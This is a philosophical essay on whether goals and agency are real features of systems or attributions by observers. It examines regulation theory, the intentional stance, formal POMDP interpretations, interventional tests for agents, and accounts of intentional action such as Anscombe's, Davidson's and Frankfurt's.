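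Cameron can't use this reply as it stands, because he counts regulators as agents even when their only purposes are the ones people gave them. But DiFrisco and Gawne's argument is less of a problem for him than for many of their opponents, because he never claimed that agency was something beyond mechanisms and their evolution. Their preferred explanation, feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection, is close to his account of where goals come from. If they are right, he can keep his answer to the regress and would lose only his reason for calling the result agency.

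## Whether goals belong to the system or to its describer

If feedback and natural selection explain everything an organism does, its goals may be only a convenient way of describing it. Cameron, who partly agrees, is a realist about representations, such as the position of a thermostat's valve, but an instrumentalist about goals, meaning that he treats them as useful for explaining behaviour without claiming that they exist. In his view, goals are postulates in a theorist's account and "do not represent realities in the world".

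Cameron has reasons for treating goals differently from physical parts. Someone who takes a thermostat apart can find the valve and measure its position, but no part of the device is the goal. He defines goals as possible worlds, and when an engine has overheated, the actual world isn't one of the goal worlds. He also wants to avoid treating a goal as something in the future that causes present behaviour.

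Even what a state represents depends partly on who describes it. The moustached bat hunts by echolocation, and a theorist can describe one of its brain states as representing either a moth or the pitch, loudness and direction of an echo. Cameron prefers the second description because the bat may never combine these signals into a single object. Similarly, when a cat pounces, "prey" is the theorist's concept and not the cat's. But he insists that such states represent the world whether or not anyone interprets them, because they make the animal's behaviour suit its surroundings.

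Cameron's definitions of representation and action both depend on the agent's goals, so it is hard to be a realist about representations but not about goals. If goals exist only in a theory, then whether a thing represents anything or acts seems to depend on the theory too.

### A regress of describers

Theorists are also agents, as Cameron says at the start of his abstract. Suppose a thing has goals only if a theorist describes it as having them. Describing is an act, so the theorist must have goals too. A second theorist then has to describe the first, a third has to describe the second, and so on. Cameron would avoid an endless series of designers but face the same problem with describers.

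People can't get their goals from describing each other, even though description, unlike design, can be mutual. If Ann has goals only because Ben describes her, and Ben has goals only because Ann describes him, each must already be an agent before the other can become one. Also, if goals depended on description, nothing would have had goals until people began describing things, but Cameron thinks that people evolved from simpler agents.

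He has a good reply, similar to the one he could give about boundaries. In his account, the world physically causes changes in the agent, which physically cause its actions. A theorist divides this process into perception, representation and action, but the process would be the same if nobody divided it.

Cameron's wording supports this reply. He often writes that a thing is "apt for description" in terms of agency. A bacterium that nobody observes can still be apt for description as seeking food, just as sugar that never gets wet is still soluble. A theorist can likewise be an agent without anyone describing her, which avoids the regress.

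However, this reply makes goals look real after all, because something about the bacterium must make this description fit it and not a pebble. Cameron says that describing a thing as a system is essentially counterfactual, meaning that it covers what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. For example, if a thermostat regulates an engine's temperature, its valve would have opened further on a steeper hill. Whether it would have is as much a fact about the thermostat as the valve's position, whatever any theorist thinks, although a single measurement can't reveal it.

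Cameron could answer that the same counterfactual facts fit several goals. A theorist might say that *E. coli* is climbing a chemical gradient, looking for food or trying to survive. But these descriptions can lead to different predictions, for example about how the bacterium would respond to a useless substance that binds to its receptors. Instrumentalism about goals is most plausible where theorists could know all the counterfactual facts and still be free to choose which goal to attribute. How free they would be depends on what makes it correct to attribute a goal.

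### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett holds that an attribution is correct if it helps to predict behaviour. When we take the intentional stance towards something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. He contrasts this with the physical stance, which uses physical laws, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as designed. In a line Cameron quotes, Dennett says that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance.

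In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, Dennett considered a lectern that we could describe as staying put because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes that it is already there. This correctly predicts what the lectern will do, but we already knew that, so the attribution adds nothing. A car's thermostat is a less clear case. A driver who thinks of it as wanting a cool engine can predict the valve's behaviour without knowing how it works, but a mechanic who knows that hot water lifts the valve gains very little from thinking of it this way.

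This makes it look as if having goals depends on the ignorance of the person making the prediction. Dennett replied by imagining Martians who could predict human behaviour from physics alone, without needing to mention beliefs. He argued that they would still miss a real pattern. A stockbroker could place the same order with many different movements of the fingers and voice, all with the same effect on the market, and Martians who followed only the physical details would not see what these movements had in common.

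Predictive success therefore seems to be a fact about the system in relation to a predictor. Similarly, it is a fact about grass that cows can live on it, even though not every animal can. Once we specify what a predictor knows and can calculate, the system determines whether the intentional stance will help. This is true even if nobody makes the predictions, so the account doesn't lead to a regress of describers.

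Cameron asks for more than prediction. Suppose a heater on a timer happened to match the weather all winter. We could have predicted its behaviour by assuming it wanted a warm room, but nothing in it varied with the temperature, so Cameron would deny that it represented the cold.

### Maps from states to beliefs and goals

Simon McGregor and others have tried to make the intentional stance mathematically precise, in work on what they call "as-if" agency. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), for instance, deals with attributing goals and beliefs to processes that involve chance. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) change Dennett's test by assuming that we already know exactly how a system works, which they admit is a strong assumption, and asking whether a given set of beliefs and goals is consistent with its workings.

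A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden. Each action has some probability of leading to each new hidden state and producing each signal. Each action also earns a reward that depends on the hidden state. Solving a POMDP means choosing actions that maximise expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

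Biehl and Virgo treat the system as a machine whose output depends only on its internal state, and which moves to a new state when it receives an input. An observer interprets the machine by choosing a POMDP and a map, ψ, which assigns to each internal state *m* a belief ψ(*m*). This belief gives a probability to every hidden state. The interpretation has to meet two conditions:

1. When an input takes the machine from *m* to *m*′, ψ(*m*′) is the belief that Bayes' theorem gives to someone who believed ψ(*m*), took the machine's action and received that input.
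2. The machine's output in each state is the best action for someone with that state's belief and the chosen rewards.

The rewards that define the goal need not exist anywhere in the machine, and the machine never receives them. Its beliefs can also be false, because the conditions require only that the beliefs change properly and that the actions suit them. Biehl and Virgo use "agent" to mean the machine together with its interpretation.

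### A heater with two states

Suppose that a heater has only two states, on and off. At the start of each hour its sensor sends signal 1 or signal 2. Signal 1 puts the heater on for that hour and signal 2 puts it off, whatever it was doing before. An observer proposes the following interpretation:

- The hidden state is the weather, which is equally likely to be cold or mild each hour, whatever it was before.
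- Signal 1 indicates cold and signal 2 indicates mild, and the sensor is right 90 per cent of the time.
- "On" is the belief that the probability of cold is 0.9, and "off" is the belief that it is 0.1.
- The reward is 1 for heating in cold weather or staying off in mild weather, and 0 otherwise.

To check the first condition, we calculate what someone should believe after signal 1:

P(cold | signal 1) = (0.9 × 0.5)/(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

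Signal 1 turns the heater on, and "on" is the belief that the probability is 0.9, as the condition requires. The same calculation for signal 2 gives 0.1, which matches "off".

For the second condition, someone who thinks cold has a probability of 0.9 can expect a reward of 0.9 from heating and 0.1 from staying off, so heating is best when the heater is on. When it is off, the figures are reversed and staying off is best. Heating doesn't change the weather, so there is no future reward to consider. The interpretation meets both conditions.

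The conditions do exclude some interpretations. Suppose the observer keeps these beliefs but says that the weather never changes. A second consecutive signal of 1 should then raise the probability of cold from 0.9 to about 0.99. But the heater is in the same state after two signals as after one, so the map can't assign it a stronger belief, and the interpretation fails.

Many other descriptions also pass. If the observer says that the sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, the beliefs can be 0.8 and 0.2. The goal can vary too. If we keep the original beliefs but change the reward for heating in cold weather from 1 to *R*, heating is best in the "on" state when 0.9*R* is more than 0.1, and staying off is best in the "off" state when 0.1*R* is less than 0.9. Both conditions hold for any *R* between 1/9 and 9, so one observer can say that the heater cares mostly about warmth and another that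 it cares mostly about saving fuel.

Another interpretation reverses the goal. Signal 1 now indicates mild weather, "on" is the belief that the weather is probably mild, and the reward is for heating in *mild* weather and staying off in the cold. This interpretation also passes, because the calculations are the same with "cold" and "mild" exchanged. If signal 1 in fact usually comes in cold weather, the heater can be interpreted either as wanting to heat when it is cold and usually being right about the weather, or as wanting to heat when it is mild and usually being wrong.

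We can exclude the second interpretation by comparing the signals with the actual weather and requiring most of the heater's beliefs to be true. Dennett's method does something like this, because it starts with the beliefs a thing ought to have in its situation. Biehl and Virgo leave this requirement out because they want to allow for agents with mistaken models of the world.

Virgo and colleagues, who used similar maps in their 2025 regulator theorem, doubt that it makes sense to ask which interpretation is correct. If it does, they say, the question is about something outside the system, such as its designer's intention. But the weather is also outside the heater, and no observer decides it, so looking beyond the system can narrow the observer's choice of interpretations as well as widen it.

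The example is also unusually simple. Dennett argued in *True Believers* that as a thermostat gets more ways of sensing and affecting the world, fewer interpretations fit it. A heater that counted signals, measured humidity and could open windows would have to meet the two conditions in many more states. More than one description of its goals might still fit, but an observer would have much less freedom in choosing one.

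### The test by intervention

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that a system is an agent if we can describe its behaviour more briefly by giving it an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

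Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.3. If experimenters now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It should also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice makes it slip three times out of four, because trying to go left will then usually take it right.

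Experiments of this kind can also show which outcome is the goal. How slippery the ice is matters to the mouse only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. If experimenters broke that connection, for instance by giving out cheese at random, the ice would no longer affect the mouse's choice. Getting the cheese matters to the mouse even if it has no further effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore identify the cheese, rather than a particular square, as the mouse's goal.

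A thermostat would have responded suitably to a different disturbance, but this test is stricter. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

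This is close to Taylor's claim that a machine's purpose belongs to its designer. But this view doesn't restart the regress of designers, because the mouse can pass the test without having a designer. Kenton and colleagues say something similar about programs that learn by reinforcement. Most would adapt only if someone retrained them, so the training process is an agent but the finished program generally isn't.

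If the test is right, Cameron is wrong about goals in two ways. Goals are more than useful postulates, because experimenters can discover them, and his favourite example has no goals of its own.

The test still leaves several choices to the observer, including which variables to include in the model. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because it makes the grass green and would probably water it less if the grass needed less. If his sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that included only the sprinkler and the grass, although he could still walk round his garden.

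The number of agents identified in a system can also depend on how detailed the model of it is. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning program in which one part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model of the program contains two agents, because the critic's goal is to predict accurately and the actor's is to act on the predictions, while a coarser model contains only one.

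The observer also has to decide how long to wait. The mouse needs time to learn that its actions have different effects, perhaps over many trials. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may grow warmer fur over evolutionary time. An hour-long experiment would detect only the first kind of adaptation.

The experimenters choose the variables and the time allowed, which determines what they are asking but not whether the mouse changes direction.

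### A system's own coarse-graining

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to find variables that are determined by the system itself. They argue that some systems do their own coarse-graining, grouping many detailed physical states into one. In a cell, the rules by which molecules interact determine which molecular differences have any effect, so states that differ only in other ways are in practice the same for the cell. The resulting large-scale states in turn limit what the molecules do, without adding a new physical force. This loop can also generate an anticipated state that guides what the system does next.

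*E. coli* responds to a rise in temperature by suppressing genes for respiration, in anticipation of a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the usual relationship between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. Horibe and Suzuki take this as evidence that the response belongs to the bacterium's own organisation and doesn't follow from physical laws alone.

If this idea works, it could settle some disputes about description. For example, a bat that never combined the parts of an echo into one object would have no state for "moth" in its own coarse-graining. A theorist who said it was hunting moths would be adding a distinction the bat didn't make.

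Horibe and Suzuki require an agent to have such a loop and to generate its own organisation rather than get it from a designer. They say a bacterium minimally meets both conditions. The Watt governor fails because its arms affect the valve by direct physical coupling, without compressing information. Large language models do compress information and use the results, but developers train them to satisfy external objectives.

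The verdict on the governor is doubtful. Many arrangements of the steam's molecules produce the same arm angle, and the valve responds only to that angle, which looks like coarse-graining too. The design condition also makes a system's goals depend on its origin. If a chemist built an exact copy of *E. coli*, it would distinguish the same states and respond in the same ways, but someone would have designed its organisation.

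Horibe and Suzuki's account also depends on an observer. They treat a lasting gap between a system's own dynamics and an observer's model of them as a sign of agency. They recognise that such a gap could also come from a poor model, so they rely on how the system's organisation arose. They also accept that their proposed measures of coarse-graining and downward causation are external evaluations, which observers must apply to variables they have identified.

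Even if a system did determine its own variables, that wouldn't determine its goals, because a system can anticipate a state without seeking it. In another of Horibe and Suzuki's examples, bacteria anticipate damage from reactive oxygen chemicals and move away, apparently to avoid it. To tell which states they seek, we would have to disturb the bacteria and see which states they restored and which they escaped, and the result would not depend on how anyone described the bacteria.

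## Whether regulation captures intentional action

Cameron concludes that all human actions are regulatory, including the most deliberate, so he has to account for reasons, plans and changes of mind, which bacteria don't have. People may mention these when we ask what they are after, which is usually how we find out, whereas we can find out which states a bacterium seeks by disturbing it.

### Purpose as a basic category

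Richard Taylor argued that a machine's purposes belong to its designer. In 1966 he also held that purpose is as basic a category as cause and that neither reduces to the other. According to Cameron, Taylor thought nobody could even describe purposeful behaviour using only the concepts of physical science. A physiologist could list every event in a driver's nerves and muscles without mentioning that the driver turned the wheel *in order to* buy petrol.

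Even if the list doesn't include purposes, they may not be something in addition to what it does include. A list of the positions and speeds of all the cars on a road doesn't include a traffic jam either, but cars with those positions and speeds can make up one.

Cameron agrees with Taylor that purpose does not reduce to physics. He calls himself a naturalist but not a physicalist, because he denies that functional theories reduce to physical ones, even though everything in a functioning system obeys physical laws. The two disagree about whether purpose reduces to regulation. To show that it doesn't, Taylor would need examples of purposes that regulation leaves out.

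Taylor's own account of action also explains little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes his 1966 view as agent-causal, meaning that the agent causes the action in a way that can't be reduced to events in the agent causing it. A standard objection, which goes back to the philosopher C. D. Broad, is that such views don't explain why an action happens when it does. The driver existed all morning, so citing him doesn't explain why the wheel turned at ten past ten. If Taylor adds that the driver had just seen a filling station, he is using an event to explain the timing.

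Taylor is more persuasive about ability. He argued that "I can move my finger" means that moving it is within my power, not just that it might move for all anyone knows. Cameron says an observer who can't predict what a complex agent will do must say that it could have acted otherwise. But if neither a patient nor her doctor knows whether an anaesthetic has worn off, neither can predict whether her finger will move when she tries, and their ignorance doesn't give her any power over it. A regulatory account can do better by saying that she can move her finger if it would move in whatever way her goal required, which doesn't depend on what anyone can predict.

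### Goals that don't exist

People often pursue things that aren't there. A torpedo can steer by sound from a ship, but someone digging for treasure that nobody buried gets no signals from it. If a goal had to be an object in a feedback loop, the digger would have no goal.

The usual reply is that a goal is a possible state, not an object. A heater too weak for a very cold night runs continuously, although the room never reaches 20 °C. The digger's goal is likewise a state, that of *having* the treasure. He moves on when he hits rock, checks the map again, and would stop if he found a chest of gold. These facts identify his goal even if there is no chest. Cameron's definition of goals as possible worlds allows for this, since the treasure exists in some possible worlds.

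Impossible goals are harder to account for. For centuries, mathematicians tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a result about π which implies that this is impossible. Dividing every angle into three equal parts with the same tools is also impossible. Neither construction exists in any possible world, so if goals are sets of possible worlds, both goals are the same empty set, even though someone trying to square the circle is not trying to trisect angles.

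We can distinguish the two mathematicians by how each tests an attempt. One compares areas and the other compares angles, and each treats a mismatch as an error. This works only if they have some representation of what would count as success. Cameron allows that some agents represent their goals, such as a student who decides to work for a degree. But his definition of goals fits thermostats, which need no such representation, better than it fits mathematicians.

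### Reasons and the question "why?"

In her 1957 book *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe characterised intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Someone who asks "Why?" in this sense wants to know the agent's reason for acting, not just a cause. Pollen, for example, can cause a sneeze without being anyone's reason for sneezing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Anscombe's best-known example, in which a man is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water to a house. The water is poisoned, and he wants to kill the people who live there because he thinks this will bring world peace. His answers order the descriptions of what he is doing from means to ends, and show under which of them he is acting intentionally. If he said he hadn't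 realised he was pumping water, he would not be pumping it intentionally.

We can put an engine thermostat's behaviour in a similar order. The valve lifts to let more water flow, and the water flows to cool the engine. Regulation also captures Anscombe's point that if someone means to press the left button and presses the right one, the mistake is in what she did and not in her idea of what she was doing. Similarly, when a car with cruise control set to 65 slows to 62, the device corrects the speed and leaves the setting alone.

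But we have to answer "Why?" for the thermostat. The man at the pump knows what he is doing and thinks world peace justifies it, though he could come to see that it doesn't. Nothing in the thermostat corresponds to thinking that something justifies what it does.

Many animals seem to lack this too. O'Brien contrasts her cat, which breaks off its hunt because it finds a dog threatening, with a child who stops reaching for an apple because she thinks it belongs to her friend and taking it would be wrong. The child treats this as a reason and can see herself as open to criticism. O'Brien suggests that we could still count both as intentional agents and use responsiveness to reasons to identify a narrower group. A defender of regulation could accept this, but would still have to explain how the child differs from the cat.

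Cameron plays down the difference. He writes that his decisions come from "my states that I call my reasons", just as his cat goes out at night for her reasons. He thinks a dog that barks at a cat in a tree, a child who runs to meet a car and an adult who sells his car after a letter from the bank all respond rationally to their situations, though each may be mistaken.

This broad use of "reason" covers any state that makes a response suitable, so the warmth of the water would be the valve's reason for opening. Cameron does recognise a further ability, agreeing with the philosopher John McDowell that people who can knowingly articulate their responsibility for what they do have entered "the space of reasons". But he treats this as a matter of joining a community's practices, as he does belief.

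### Belief as something people attribute

According to the standard theory of action, beliefs and desires cause what people do. Cameron thinks that beliefs and desires are attributions people make in a shared language, and he denies that a belief is a physical state with direct causal powers. In his view, representations in a person's nervous system cause action. Most of these representations do not involve concepts.

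He illustrates this by imagining how a language might develop. At first, people use signs only for things in the world. Someone asking for food is producing the sign that gets him food, not referring to his desire. Later, people start to talk about the signs themselves and to call remarks true or false, and only then can they say what somebody *believes*.

Cameron's rule for attributing beliefs is roughly that one speaker may honestly say that another believes something if and only if she has evidence that he would honestly affirm it, assuming he has the relevant concepts, is thinking normally, and is willing and able to speak. For example, if a passenger has evidence that the driver would say the tank is nearly empty if she asked, she can say he believes it is.

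One advantage of this account is that it explains why people are less confident attributing beliefs to infants and frogs, which can't affirm anything, than to adults. Cameron discusses a child of fifteen months who answers "I don't know" when asked where something is. He thinks the child is probably following a practice for answering such questions, not reporting an inner state. The account also fits Anscombe's question "Why?", since people ask it of one another and learn what sort of answer to give.

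However, the rule depends on the word "honestly". To affirm something honestly is normally to say what one believes, so the rule relies on the notion it is supposed to explain. Cameron could instead define an affirmation as honest if the speaker's representations of the world cause it and match its content. But a speaker with such representations has something very like beliefs in the ordinary sense.

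Davidson's argument that reasons must be causes raises a similar problem. Larry went to the barber for a haircut, although he also wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed the barber sold it. He would honestly affirm both desires and both beliefs, so Cameron's rule allows us to attribute them all, but it doesn't determine which desire and belief explain the trip.

Cameron says attributions of belief are *associated* with representations that have causal powers. He could say that the haircut explains the trip because the representations associated with wanting a haircut caused the trip. But then reasons would refer to inner causes after all, if only indirectly, and his account would be close to the standard theory he set out to improve.

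He could instead appeal to what the agent would have done if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a proposal by philosophers who think that explanations by goals are not causal. Mary ate asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. She would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had been unhealthy, so she ate it for her health. This suits a regulatory account, which already identifies goals by what a system would do in other circumstances.

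The proposal fails when someone has a backup reason. Suppose Mary ate the asparagus for her health, but would have eaten it for the taste if she had learned it was unhealthy. She would have eaten it either way, so this test can't show that she ate it for her health. As Davidson argued, we need to know what actually led her to eat it.

Cameron's account therefore explains how people talk about belief better than it explains reasons. It specifies when a passenger may say what the driver believes. Anscombe asked how the driver's own view of his situation bears on what he does, and Cameron largely addresses a different question.

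### Acts that go according to plan

Cameron's condition is that behaviour is regulated only if some of the events that affect it are unpredictable for the system. Suppose a woman decides to recite the alphabet alone in a quiet room. She knows every letter in advance and nothing unexpected happens. She is plainly reciting it on purpose, but by Cameron's condition the recital seems to be merely programmed rather than regulated.

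Cameron replies that acts within a plan are regulatory even when everything goes smoothly, because if something had gone wrong, the agent would have noticed and perhaps changed the plan. He says something similar about cycling and playing a well-rehearsed piece of music. The separate movements have become automatic, but some of them remain the agent's acts because the agent can stop or restart them.

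This reply replaces the condition about unpredictability with the better test of whether a different disturbance would have led to a suitably different response. The reciter passes because she would probably go back for M if she skipped from L to N, and she would speak louder if a lorry went past, whereas a recording of the alphabet would do neither.

Some planned acts are over too quickly to correct. Someone can flick a switch, for example, before she could use any feedback about the movement. But she aimed her finger at the switch, and would have aimed elsewhere if the switch had been elsewhere. Cameron counts this feedforward control as regulation, so quick acts are not exceptions.

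A more serious limit of the reply is that corrections help explain how the recital stays on course, but not why the woman is reciting the alphabet rather than the months of the year. They also don't make the recital intentional. On most views, a sleepwalker who steps round a chair and turns a door handle does neither on purpose. Readiness to correct an act is probably necessary for most planned actions, but something else has to distinguish the woman from the sleepwalker.

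### Choosing and revising goals

A thermostat keeps whatever setting someone gives it, but people choose their goals and sometimes give them up. The American philosopher Michael Bratman has studied how people hold on to goals they have chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with someone who can't decide between holidays in Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach, which seem equally attractive. Once she intends to go to Daytona Beach, the question is settled, and she can book a hotel. If she kept reopening the question, booking anything would be pointless.

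Bratman's account of why people stick to plans fits regulation fairly well, even though an intention of this kind works partly by making a person respond to fewer things. Regulators also need stable goals. If a thermostat's dial moved to match the room's temperature, there would never be an error to correct.

Revising a goal requires at least one more level. Suppose a heater costs 20p a day for each degree it warms a room, which would otherwise be at 5 °C. Keeping the room at 20 °C costs £3 a day. A second device keeps the daily cost at or below £2.50, so it lowers the setting to 17.5 °C. If the price falls to 16p, 20 °C costs only £2.40, and the device restores the original setting. The device has changed the heater's goal twice in response to circumstances, without anyone touching the dial.

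But nothing in this system reconsiders the budget. We could add a third device to adjust it, but that device would have a fixed goal. Either the top goal never changes, or the levels go on forever, or the goals at different levels adjust one another.

Cameron seems to think the highest goals are fixed, since he calls survival and reproduction the prime goals of natural agents. Yet people go on hunger strike and take vows of celibacy. He allows for such cases by saying that goals can conflict, and that a group's conventions may lead someone to act against their own survival. That is sensible, but it makes survival one goal among several rather than the standard by which people revise all the others.

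Mutual adjustment is more promising. Our second device could raise the budget whenever the room fell below 15 °C, so that neither cost nor comfort always took priority. People's goals often seem to adjust to one another in this way. Someone who works long hours to provide for her children may cut back when she finds that she never sees them, and later work more when money runs short.

Even so, having one goal control another doesn't settle which of them the person identifies with. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons are distinctive because they care about their own motives. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be free of that desire. A regulation theory can easily model the second desire as a regulator of the first. But Gary Watson objected that the second desire is only another desire, and being about the first doesn't make it any more the smoker's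 own. Likewise, a higher-level regulator may have more power than the one below it without being any more the person's own.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman answers that some policies have this authority because they help hold a person's life together over time and specify which desires count as reasons. A person can also re-examine these policies. A regulatory account can borrow the idea of holding a life together, which sounds like keeping something stable against disturbances, but it can't so easily borrow the idea that policies specify which desires count as reasons.

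This matters most when people change their highest standards. Suppose a man who has never cared about animals comes to think, after an argument with his daughter, that their suffering matters. A blow to the head could have produced the same change. The difference seems to be that the argument gave him a reason. If we say he was already regulating for consistency among his judgements, then his regulator has to detect when one judgement counts against another, and that is recognising a reason. An account with several levels of regulation can describe how his goals changed, but it assumes the ability to recognise reasons, which is what made the change a revision rather than an accident.

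Cameron sets a lower standard for choice. He writes that a guided missile that corrects its course after a gust of wind "chose to correct in that way". But the missile did not choose its target, and the objection was about choosing targets.

### The climber who lets go

The strongest argument for a regulatory account concerns the standard theory's requirement that beliefs and desires cause a movement in the right way. In 1973, Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the other man falls.

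The climber's desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he didn't let go on purpose. Arguably he did nothing at all. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the right mental states cause the right movement in the wrong way. Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what the right way is.

Frankfurt suggested in 1978 that philosophers should distinguish actions by whether the agent guides a movement while it is happening. They had been trying to distinguish them by what happens before the movement. His example was a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he doesn't brake or turn the wheel. The car is still moving under his guidance, because he is ready and able to intervene.

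Guidance explains why the climber did not act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have proposed that an action must be sensitive to what the agent needs to do. If the rope had been sticky, a climber who was letting go deliberately would have pulled his fingers free, but the unnerved climber's hands would not have pulled any harder. If he had realised that a safety latch held the rope to his body, so that letting go would achieve nothing, his hands would have loosened anyway, whereas a climber acting deliberately would have looked for the latch.

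These facts distinguish a regulator from a mechanism that merely happens to produce a useful result. The coasting driver is like a thermostat when the engine stays at the right temperature, since neither makes a correction but both would if necessary. Regulation thus supplies the "right way" that the standard theory needed, and the concept wasn't invented to solve the problem of the climber.

A response controlled by feedback counts as a person's intentional action only if the feedback serves the goal for which the person wanted the response. Suppose an actor wants to convince a doctor that he has a fever. Worrying about it makes him hot, and he starts to sweat. Feedback controls the sweating to keep his body temperature steady, and he won't stop sweating when the doctor is convinced. The sweating is therefore not his intentional action, even though he wanted to sweat.

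Regulation also helps with cases in which someone acts but gets the intended result by luck. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses by a mile, but the noise starts a stampede of wild pigs that tramples the enemy to death. Feedback alone can't explain why the killing wasn't intentional, because nobody guides a bullet after firing it, even in an ordinary murder. The difference is in how the result depends on the aim. If a competent gunman's victim had stood a little further to the left, the gunman would have aimed further left and still hit him. Sommerhoff calls this kind of match between aim and target directive correlation. The death by stampede didn't result from such a match.

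### Cases that feedback does not settle

In 1979, Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intention from her brain and then stimulates her nerves so that her body makes the intended movement. The movement is sensitive to her intention, since a different intention would have led to a different movement. Yet Peacocke thought it was not her action, because she did not originate it.

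We can't rule out every causal chain that passes through another person. John Bishop imagined an assistant who holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The patient's movements depend on what the assistant does, but they still seem to be her own actions. Bishop thought this case differed from the neurophysiologist's because information about the movement returns to the patient's brain, where she can use it to correct the movement, while in the neurophysiologist's case it goes only to him. Bishop therefore required that if feedback about a movement returns to anyone's central mental processes, it must return to the agent's.

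*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues that this is not enough. The neurophysiologist could also pass information back to the patient, so that both of them received it. Or mirrors and fake images could give someone false information about her own body. If she used it to control her movements and happened to move as she intended, she would meet Bishop's conditions by luck. T. I. Nielsen created a similar illusion in a 1963 experiment, in which people saw someone else's hand moving in step with their own and took it for theirs.

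| Case | Who gets information about the movement? | Is it the person's own action? |
|---|---|---|
| The unnerved climber | The climber, but he doesn't use it to guide his hands | No |
| The assistant holding wires | The patient | Yes |
| The neurophysiologist | The neurophysiologist | No, according to Peacocke and Bishop |
| The neurophysiologist who reports back | Both | Yes on Bishop's conditions, but disputed |
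| The mirrors | The person, but it is false | Yes on Bishop's conditions, but this seems wrong |

The mirrors are the easier case for a regulatory account. A thermostat doesn't regulate a room's temperature if its sensor is in another room, even if the temperature happens to be right. Likewise, the feedback has to come from the movement itself. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* points out that stating this requirement precisely leads to well-known difficulties about what makes a signal carry information about one thing and not another. Cameron faces the same difficulties with representation, so the requirement doesn't add new ones.

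The case of the neurophysiologist who reports back is harder, because there are two regulators. He adjusts the patient's arm to match her intention, and she adjusts her intention in response to his reports. It seems plausible that she moves her arm as a captain turns a ship, on purpose but through someone else's action. But we can't tell from facts about feedback whether this is the right description or whether he should count as part of her nervous system. We can use regulation to identify what is controlling the arm, but not to decide where one agent stops and the other begins.

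Frankfurt notes that when a person's pupils widen in fading light, a mechanism guides them, but the person doesn't. He therefore requires that the guidance of an action come from the agent and not merely from some mechanism in the agent's body. Cameron similarly distinguishes the body's self-regulation, such as sweating, from the actions of what he calls the integrated agent. Neither distinction follows from the concept of regulation, which applies equally to bodily processes and to actions.

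### Action without intentions

If guidance is what the climber lacked, it may matter more to action in general than intention does. Philosophers have usually assumed that intention distinguishes active from passive movement. Jones (2017) argues in *The Biological Foundations of Action* that this assumption has led them to neglect active behaviour that doesn't depend on intentions, including much of what animals do and people's "mindless" actions.

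Someone who drums her fingers during a phone call is a likely example. She has no goal in doing it and may not know that she is doing it. But her fingers will shift to one side if a cup is in the way, and she can stop as soon as she notices. It is also more natural to say that she is drumming her fingers than that her fingers are moving. On the standard theory, she must have a hidden intention or else she is not acting. On a regulatory account, the drumming can count as action because she guides the movement.

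This supports Cameron's view that a thing can act without the kind of intentions people have, though it need not extend to thermostats. Cameron still calls every act of agency intentional, but he means only that it serves the agent's goals. Jones connects this primitive kind of action with whole organisms and their autopoiesis, or self-production.

Mindless action also makes it harder to explain *deliberate* action as regulation. If people guide their mindless movements too, guidance can't be what makes a movement intentional in the everyday sense. Suppose one climber shifts his grip absent-mindedly and another deliberately lets go of the rope. Both guide their hands and would adjust if the rope slipped, but only the second could tell us why he did it.

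Regulation explains how the second climber keeps trying when the rope sticks, how he can tell that he hasn't yet let go, and why he stops if his partner reaches a ledge and the danger passes. But he also judged that his own safety justified dropping another man, and he might have judged otherwise. A regulatory account can include his safety among his goals and add a higher level of control that could have overruled it, but it has yet to explain what he could get right or wrong in deciding whether his safety justified letting go.
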